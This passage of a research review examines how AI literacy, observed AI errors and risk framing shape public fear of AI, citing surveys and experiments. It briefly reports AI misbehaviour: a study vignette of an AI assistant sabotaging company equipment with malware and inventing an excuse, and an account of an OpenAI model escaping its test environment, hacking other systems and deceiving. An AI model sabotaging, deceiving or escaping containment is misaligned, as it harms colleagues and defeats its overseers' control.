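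AI experts are a better test of what knowledge does, and they are much calmer than the public. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,013 people who had written papers for or presented at AI conferences. Only 15% of these experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, against 51% of the public. The two groups nevertheless worried about many of the same things:

| | Experts | Public |
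|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |

Experts were at least as concerned as the public about inaccuracy, so their calm doesn't come from overlooking AI's errors. It probably doesn't come from seeing those errors as proof of AI's limits either, since 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. A simpler explanation is that people who are optimistic about AI choose to work on it, and then stand to gain from its success. Even so, 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than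 too much, close to the public's six in ten. The experts answered between August and October 2024, well before the warnings of 2026, and those who chose to respond may not represent their field.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave ordinary people multiple-choice tests on AI and found across seven studies that those who scored lower were generally more willing to use it. Yet when the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose the more knowledgeable ones.

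The fifth study, of 1,000 people on Prolific, bears most directly on fear. Participants took a 17-question test and rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, from recommending music to piloting a plane. They also said how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, cost them their humanity, or make them lose the ability to connect with each other. People with lower scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more, yet were slightly more interested in using it. The differences were small. On seven-point scales, people who answered five more questions correctly rated AI's capability about 0.35 points higher and their fear about 0.45 points lower, on average.

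This result doesn't fit the reassurance reading well, because the group with the lower opinion of AI's abilities was more fearful. But the result compares groups, so it doesn't prove that the individuals who thought least of AI were the most afraid. The test also measured general knowledge about AI, which is broader than knowledge of its errors.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it because it seems magical to them. If an AI system can predict which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows little about AI may imagine that it has a sense of humour and feel awe. Someone who knows more will put the result down to pattern matching and feel less awe. In the fifth study, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and reported more awe. These two feelings statistically accounted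 for the link between low knowledge and interest in using AI. The link became stronger when the researchers took perceived capability and fear into account, which suggests that people with low scores were interested in AI despite their fears.

The researchers measured all of this in one sitting, so the explanation gets better support from the seventh study, which varied the tasks. Some participants considered tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, and those with lower scores were again more willing to have AI do them. Others considered tasks that need qualities people already associate with machines, and those with higher scores were more willing. The magic explanation predicts this reversal, because people are not awed when a computer calculates.

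Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, challenged part of this work by reanalysing the third study, in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. The original analysis averaged the five answers. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the overall result but found that it came mostly from image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps, which most participants had never used. For each standard deviation of additional knowledge, the odds of having tried such a tool were 32% lower. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis used the original study's control variables. People who know little about AI may therefore be more willing to try less common AI products, but may not use chatbots more than other people do. This would fit the Rutgers survey, in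 which daily users knew about as much about AI as everyone else. The reanalysis covers only past use, so it does not affect the findings on fear and capability.

The work of Tully and colleagues also makes it harder to infer fear from behaviour. If the people who know least about AI are both more afraid of it and more willing to use it, then whether someone uses AI is a poor guide to whether they fear it.

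### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

People who worry about AI may avoid it, and this alone would make users look calmer. For example, if 10 of 50 worried people and 20 of 50 unworried people use AI daily, then 33% of daily users are worried (10 of 30), compared with 57% of the rest (40 of 70). A poll would find this 24-point gap even if using AI had no effect on worry.

This makes the tiny gap in the Rutgers survey more surprising. Either few people avoid AI because they are worried, or something makes users more worried and cancels out the effect of avoidance. Bad experiences with AI could make users more worried, but the gap could also reflect age. Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults, although many young people use it. If daily users are younger than other people, they will tend to be more negative, possibly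 for reasons unrelated to their experience with AI. Users in Li and colleagues' sample were also more likely than non-users to have a degree or work experience in a computer-related field (29% compared with 19%).

Adjusting the figures for age and education would still leave differences in temperament. A more promising approach would be to compare workers whose jobs require them to use AI with workers in similar jobs that don't. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said that their job required it. Worried workers in such jobs cannot easily avoid AI, so the comparison would be less distorted by worried people choosing not to use it.

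A few small studies provide better evidence by following the same people over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people three times over more than a year, during which they reported becoming more dependent on AI. On a five-point scale, their negative attitudes rose slightly from 3.45 to 3.54, then fell to 3.17. Their positive attitudes also fell overall, from 3.84 to 3.65. The reassurance reading predicts this pattern, since people who discover AI's limits should become less impressed and less afraid. But people may also get used to a new technology and stop having strong feelings about it, and the two explanations can't be distinguished without a comparison group of non-users.

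Other evidence makes it less likely that experience lowers people's opinion of AI. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of how people solve problems with AI, the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 and then stayed about level at 4.9. But the systems were improving over these years, so users may have met fewer errors as they gained experience.

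*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed employees of a US state transportation department before they received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and again in the eighth week of the trial. This design is right for testing whether using AI makes people less afraid, but the questions covered usefulness, ease of use, trust and willingness to keep using the product, and none were about fear.

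Long studies also lose participants, which can skew their results. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) interviewed museum professionals about AI from 2023 to 2026, starting with 23 people and ending with 19. One of those who left had been among the most resistant to AI, so the group would have seemed more favorable to it even if nobody had changed their mind. The yearly interviews may also have led those who stayed to think about AI more than they otherwise would have. None of these studies recorded the errors each person encountered and then checked whether that person's fear of AI's power rose or fell.

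## Experiments in which people see an AI make a mistake

In these experiments, researchers decide who sees an AI system fail, so the results cannot be explained by worried people avoiding AI. In most of them, people relied less on a system after it made a mistake, and in some they also expected more trouble from other AI systems. Very few researchers have asked participants whether they became more or less afraid of AI.

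### Losing trust in an algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion, which used simple statistical models. In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a business school's laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They read details about real business students, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the percentile each had reached among their classmates. A model made the same predictions from the same data.

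The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the correct answer after each. Another saw the model's 15 predictions and the correct answers, a third did both, and the last skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's in a further round of ten. They made this choice before the round began, and it applied to all ten predictions. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the correct answer earned them a dollar.

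Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. Yet those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the group that skipped the first stage and 2.49 in the group that saw only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger on average than the model's, did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

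Pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain this, because the same thing happened when participants chose between the model and a stranger. It also happened when the task was to predict how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers. People's errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the model's.

These results don't mean that people dislike algorithms in general. Participants who had not seen the model at work chose it more often than they chose a person, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved:

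weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it came from an algorithm and 30% when it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The advice was very accurate (the true weight was 164 pounds), so nobody saw the algorithm fail. People can therefore start out trusting an algorithm more than a person and still abandon it sooner after a mistake.

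Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) also found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Mistakes by newer AI systems

Generative AI may provoke different reactions, because it can fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people who don't mind risk do best by bidding 50 cents times the success rate they expect. The table compares the actual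 bids with what such people would bid if they expected the same success rate as in the demonstration.

| Failures seen in ten tasks | Bid implied by the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Participants bid less after seeing more failures, but bids were only 6 cents lower after five failures than after one, while the change in the success rate would have justified a drop of 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so those who saw few failures may have bid cautiously because they doubted their own skill. Participants did not abandon the tool after a few errors. The experiment had no human helper for comparison, so it did not test whether people would have forgiven a person more easily.

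*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows how easily a study can exaggerate the effect of a single AI mistake. Participants could revise their judgements after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers looked for cases in which the AI contradicted something a participant was almost certain of, and the participant hardly changed their mind. After these cases, participants revised their judgement on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other cases. But stubborn people are more likely to produce such cases, whatever the AI does. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which could easily be due to chance. There was still a small drop in how far people moved towards the recommendation.

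Many experiments on errors show participants more than one failure. Participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues saw a long run of imperfect predictions, so they had better grounds for judging the model than a newspaper reader who sees one headline about an AI failure.

### Judging other AI systems by the failure of one

For public opinion, spillover to other AI systems may matter more than trust in one tool, since most people will never use the particular system they read about. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this spillover with 3,724 participants, mostly using stories about public services. One story was about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated her needs. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the rest read that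 a person had.

Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in similar experiments on a sample chosen to resemble the US population (4.81 and 4.30) and on people with a background in technology (5.30 and 4.78).

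Longoni and colleagues think the spillover occurs because people see algorithms as much alike. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, and this statistically accounted for most of the spillover. How much they knew about AI made no difference. In another experiment, some participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Among them, the gap between algorithms and people almost disappeared (4.64 compared with 4.45). Reading this was close to being told not to generalise, so the result shows that people can be persuaded not to generalise, but it is weaker evidence of why they normally do so.

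Human supervision had an even larger effect. After reading about an algorithm's failure in Michigan, participants gave a rating of 5.39 (higher is worse) to an algorithm that would make final decisions in Ohio, but only 4.30 to one that would assist a person who made them. The 4.30 rating was no worse than the 4.60 that other participants gave to a person after reading about a person's failure. Participants seem to have worried mainly about algorithms acting alone.

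Because everyone read about a failure, some of the gap could reflect a belief, held before the experiment, that algorithms make more mistakes than officials do. In several studies, the researchers told participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate but did not give separate figures for algorithms and people.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the missing comparison. In both of its preregistered experiments, whose plans were published in advance, participants read about an office assistant that either did something wrong or behaved normally. Half read that the assistant was an AI and half that it was human. The bad assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its colleagues' work, and many of them were scolded for poor performance. The normal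 assistant downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

Participants rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to do good and bad things, such as saving someone at risk to themselves or breaking the law against orders. They also rated how much moral concern the assistant and its group deserved. Study 1 had 720 participants and asked about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. Study 2 had 684 participants, who rated AIs in general and humans in general, and its assistant was called Ezal. The table shows how much bad behaviour participants expected from each group, on a scale from 1 to 7.

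| Group | After normal behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (Study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (Study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In Study 1, the spillover from one assistant's behaviour to judgments of its whole group did not differ significantly between chatbots and human assistants. A double standard appeared only in Study 2, where one bad AI hurt the reputation of all AIs but one bad human did not hurt the reputation of humanity. The same asymmetry appeared in ratings of good behaviour and of how much moral concern each group deserved.

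The double standard concerns how much the ratings changed. Even after the sabotage, participants expected less bad behaviour from AIs in general than from humans in general. One explanation is that people know much less about how AIs behave than about human wickedness, so a single case tells them more. Manoli and colleagues suggest something similar, and also that people see AIs as more alike than humans. They did not test either explanation, and Study 2 changed three things at once: the assistant had a name, the groups were much broader, and everyone rated both humans and AIs. Any of these could have produced the asymmetry.

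### Mistakes and deliberate harm

The algorithm in Arkansas got a calculation wrong, while the AI assistant in the office planned its sabotage. A bad calculation could support either the reassurance reading or the alarm reading. The sabotage leaves little room for the reassurance reading, because carrying out such a plan and inventing an excuse takes some ability. Only the sabotage suggests an AI with aims of its own, which is part of what people fear about overcapable AI.

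The two sets of experiments can't show which kind of failure alarms people more, because they used different stories and questions. A fair test would keep the harm the same and vary only the cause. For example, some participants could read that an AI cut a disabled woman's care because of a programming error, and others that it cut her care by falsifying her records to meet a target. Both groups would rate AI's abilities and how much they fear it.

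Manoli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation whose decision led to harm. Other researchers found that people blamed service robots less than the firms using them. Longoni and colleagues cite evidence that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. People may therefore expect other AI systems to fail in the same way but hold a company or an official responsible.

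### Trust, perceived power and fear

Trust in a tool, belief in its power and fear of AI in general can change independently. A driver can stop trusting a navigation app after a wrong turn without thinking that AI is weak or that it will take over. Most of the experiments measure trust, through bets, bids, advice-taking or willingness to use a service. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly presents people with five types of failure by AI agents and asks how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again.

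Dietvorst and colleagues also measured something close to perceived power. In one of the airline studies, people who had not seen the model's predictions expected it to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly. People who had seen its predictions, including its errors, expected 15.2, which was half as many but still more than twice the true figure of 6.0.

Participants could also lose trust in the model while thinking it was better than they were. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it err, and 55% did if they had.

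Other studies help explain how one failure could make AI seem weak overall. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people also assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. They infer too much about an AI's general ability from failures at easy tasks and successes at hard ones. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word might therefore decide that it could never help a criminal design a weapon.

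Anthis and colleagues found only weak signs that failures on simple tasks lower people's opinion of AI more than failures on complicated ones. Participants who saw AI fail on simple diagrams bid about a cent less than those who saw it fail on complicated diagrams, a difference that could be chance. However, their ratings of how useful AI was to them fell slightly more. For AI's mistakes to reassure people, their views would have to change much more, from thinking AI is powerful to thinking it is harmless.

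Evidence on fear is scarcer. Manoli and colleagues came closest to measuring how a failure affects fear of AI in general, because they asked participants how much bad behaviour they expected from all AIs. Ratings rose by about a point after participants read about the sabotage. But expecting AIs to behave badly is different from fearing that nobody could stop them, and the sabotage was deliberate, which may be more frightening than a mistake.

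Two other studies measured a sense of threat directly, but neither tested the effect of an error. In four experiments with 2,702 people, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 2026) described an AI as autonomous, able to feel, both or neither. Describing it as autonomous made people see AI in general as more threatening. In a dissertation on how people react to machines, Grundke had participants work with a robot or a simulated AI that could do job tasks better than people, and the participants felt that it threatened their status.

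If competence and independence make AI more threatening, evidence of incompetence might make it less threatening. This is the best experimental support for the reassurance reading, but it is indirect. A worker may be relieved that a machine can't do their job and still think autonomous weapons are dangerous. A mistake may also make an AI seem less reliable without making it seem less autonomous.

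None of these experiments found that seeing an AI make an error made people less afraid of AI. But the experiments that showed people ordinary errors didn't measure fear, so they can't rule this out.

### From the laboratory to politics

Participants in an experiment can stop using an algorithm when they lose faith in it, but citizens usually can't if a government or an employer has chosen it. Longoni and colleagues designed their experiments around this difference, since people can choose whether to apply for benefits but not whether a person or an algorithm calculates them. Parents and expectant parents who read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for family benefits than those who read about a person's failure.

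Spillover could also affect trust in institutions. In another of Longoni and colleagues' experiments, participants read about an error in one police department's work to prevent child abuse, then rated how much they would trust a different department that used the same kind of decision-maker. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.52 if both departments used an algorithm and 4.02 if both used a person. This 1.5-point gap was far larger than the half-point differences in most of the benefits experiments. Part of it may reflect an existing dislike of algorithms in police work.

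The stakes in these experiments were small. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory experiments could win up to $10, and Anthis and colleagues offered 50 cents for a successful diagram. Decisions about how to vote after an AI failure matter more to society, but voters have less reason to get the answer right because one vote rarely changes a result. Even small payments may therefore make participants more careful than voters.

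The participants also differ from the electorate. Those in Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory studies were 21 to 24 years old on average, and most of the other experiments recruited people online. This may not matter much for spillover, since Longoni and colleagues found similar effects in the samples matched to the US population. Differences in attention may matter more. Manoli and colleagues excluded about 18% of the people they recruited for failing a question about whether the assistant was human or AI. Many newspaper readers probably pay less attention than the people who remained.

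A bigger problem is that participants in these studies answered soon after seeing the error, before anyone could offer a different interpretation. After a real incident, people hear the company's excuses, rival experts and other news, and some of them forget the story. The effect could fade within days, or grow if the media keep returning to the incident. Researchers cannot tell which would happen from an experiment that ends after 20 minutes.

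Even a lasting increase in fear might not change what people want from government. When Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, people saw AI as more threatening, but their policy preferences did not change.

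## Experiments that change how AI risk is described

Most people learn about AI's dangers from headlines and speeches rather than by watching a system fail. Framing experiments imitate this by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of an issue and comparing their answers. Several recent ones measured how dangerous people think AI is, which most experiments on AI errors did not, but few of the descriptions were about AI making mistakes.

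### The distraction argument

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hanna and Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year, and also complained that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or depends on industry money.

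*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument. In one version, talk of existential risk (human extinction or permanent catastrophe) increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then caused the worry. It is also unclear why more investment would stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

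A simpler version concerns individuals. If people can worry about AI only so much, those who hear about extinction will care less about bias. The reassurance reading involves a similar trade-off in reverse, where people who hear about AI's flaws become less afraid of its power.

### What headlines about catastrophe did

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether these narratives distract individuals, using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, and nobody took part twice.

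Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome. "Likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it did. In the first experiment, they were asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in the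 second experiment and about all three in the third.

The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P |
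|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
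| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.25 is about 6% of the range of a five-point scale, and 0.31 is about 3% of the range of a ten-point scale.

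Only one result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a slight rise instead. Based on a calculation from its unadjusted P values, a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales is unlikely. Catastrophe headlines therefore distract people from present harms very little, if at all, at least in the few minutes after reading.

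Participants in the study thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, summed up the study by saying that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. The ratings don't quite show that, because people can fear an unlikely event more than a likely one. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if one of them includes the end of humanity. Some may have rated the impact of existential harm lower because they doubted it would ever happen.

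In response to the paper, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, publicly admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had not supported the version about advocacy groups either, in which campaigners against existential risk draw policymakers away from present harms. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he said, people campaigning on safety and on ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

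### Whether present harms make catastrophe seem less likely

To test the reassurance reading, we need to know whether headlines about immediate harms changed how people rated catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could answer this, because one group read only about immediate harms. However, the regression results in their article all concern the catastrophe headlines, so we can't tell from the article whether the immediate-harm headlines raised concern about catastrophe, lowered it or had no effect. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could compare that group's average rating of catastrophe with the control group's.

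The result for the catastrophe headlines is a poor guide to how that comparison would turn out. Hearing that AI might kill everyone gives people no reason to doubt that it is biased, but hearing that it cannot do simple arithmetic might give them reason to doubt that it could kill everyone.

Even a clear answer would provide little evidence about fears of incompetence, because the immediate harms in the study were mainly bias, misinformation and job losses. People who worry about these harms may be worrying about AI that works. An AI system that sorts job applications can be biased and still do what its owner wants. A deepfake does more damage if it is well made, and companies will replace more workers if AI is good at their jobs. The clearest cases of incompetence, such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent, are only a small part of what critics mean by present harms.

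Participants' ratings fell into two clusters, one for existential risks and one for immediate risks. This shows that people tell the two kinds of risk apart, but the two differ mainly in timing and scale. A person could put job losses in one cluster and human extinction in the other while blaming both on AI being too capable.

The second experiment also asked people how powerful they thought AI was and whether they supported AI governance and policies. Their answers are directly relevant to whether bad news about AI makes it look weak, but the article focuses on the distraction argument and does not discuss them.

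### Which warnings make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which warnings about AI would make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and participants picked the most and the least compelling. Forcing people to choose stops them from giving every message a high mark. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average. A message that people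 pick as most compelling about as often as least compelling scores around zero.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which scored the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and those about existential risk ranked last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

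The method only ranks messages against each other, so someone who found all 18 compelling would still have to pick one in each set as the least compelling. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether warnings about extinction, which came last, have any effect, or whether warnings about jobs, which came first, lead to action. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

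The study also used only three messages per theme, so a single message could change a theme's result. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health, which was about zero without it. A better-written message about extinction might have changed the result for existential risk. The study had no control group and did not measure anyone's fear before and after reading.

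The researchers have an interest in the result, because the lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation and the paper argues for mobilising the public to demand AI regulation. They still take the risk of extinction seriously, and hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe. They attribute the weakness of extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of comparable personal experience, but admit that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI.

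None of the six themes was AI's unreliability, so campaigners would be mistaken to read the result as evidence that people respond more to AI's everyday faults than to science fiction. AI takes jobs and helps people build weapons by being capable, so fears of both are fears of overcapability. It seems to have mattered more whether people could picture the harm happening to someone like them.

A later and much looser test suggests that a real event can help people picture the risk. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions to a script. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first version relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and that liberals found it fairly convincing but conservatives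 did not. The second version replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future catastrophe as scaremongering.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change in people's reactions came from the story. The story was also about a system that was alarmingly good at hacking, so it doesn't show how people would react to an AI that fails at simple tasks such as giving a correct recipe.

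### Describing AI as more capable

Few experimenters have tried to make AI sound more or less capable while keeping everything else the same. An indirect way to do this is to describe AI in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

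The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. Pauketat and colleagues, by contrast, found that people saw AI as more threatening when it was described as autonomous. Readers may care about what a system can do by itself but not much about the verbs used to describe it.

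Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons in power. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society (the Bayes factor for a change was about 147,000) and had less faith that testing could make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37). The result for their views on losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but changed the questions about testing and control, which could explain some of the lost faith in testing. They also compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones, not with those of the people who read the neutral articles.

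A larger study varied whether AI's effects sounded good or bad. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would create jobs and raise productivity. Others read a version saying the technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, or a balanced version. A control group read nothing, and 64% of that group wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows changes from the control group in percentage points.

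| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The optimistic and pessimistic statements both presented AI as a powerful force in the economy, but they moved opinion in opposite directions. Whether people want government to act therefore depends on whether they expect to gain or lose from AI, not only on whether they believe it is powerful. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found something similar among 2,142 Americans, who supported regulation less after reading that AI was good for the environment.

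Battiston and colleagues asked mostly about economic interventions, such as taxes on robots and a universal income, so their study provides little evidence about safety regulation. It also gives a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people what they would do. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample signed when the researchers gave them a link to it.

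Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to demonstrating what AI can do. In it, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of the workers' own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary income redistribution. The workers apparently connected what they saw with rules for the technology itself. However, the videos showed only AI succeeding, and the threat was to the workers' jobs.

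### Bringing the date closer

People who hold both fears may be worried about the mistakes of today's AI and the power of future AI. If so, telling them that powerful AI will arrive soon should make the second fear more urgent. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this idea on 2,440 US adults in March 2024. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), each of three groups read a different date when experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date.

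UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that bringing the date closer did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs. Taken together, the three groups given a date were somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss by itself. The researchers suggest that people found it more believable than an imminent date. The result could also be due to chance, since one of three similar groups can easily cross the threshold for significance while the others just miss it.

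Participants may also have already expected advanced AI soon, so the early dates gave them little reason to change their minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that in 2023, US adults typically expected both human-level AI and superintelligence within five years. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a more recent survey by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, 49% expected AI at the level of a human expert within two years. But Menon and Zhang asked about employment, so their result doesn't rule out that dates affect fear of losing control.

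### The experiment that nobody has run

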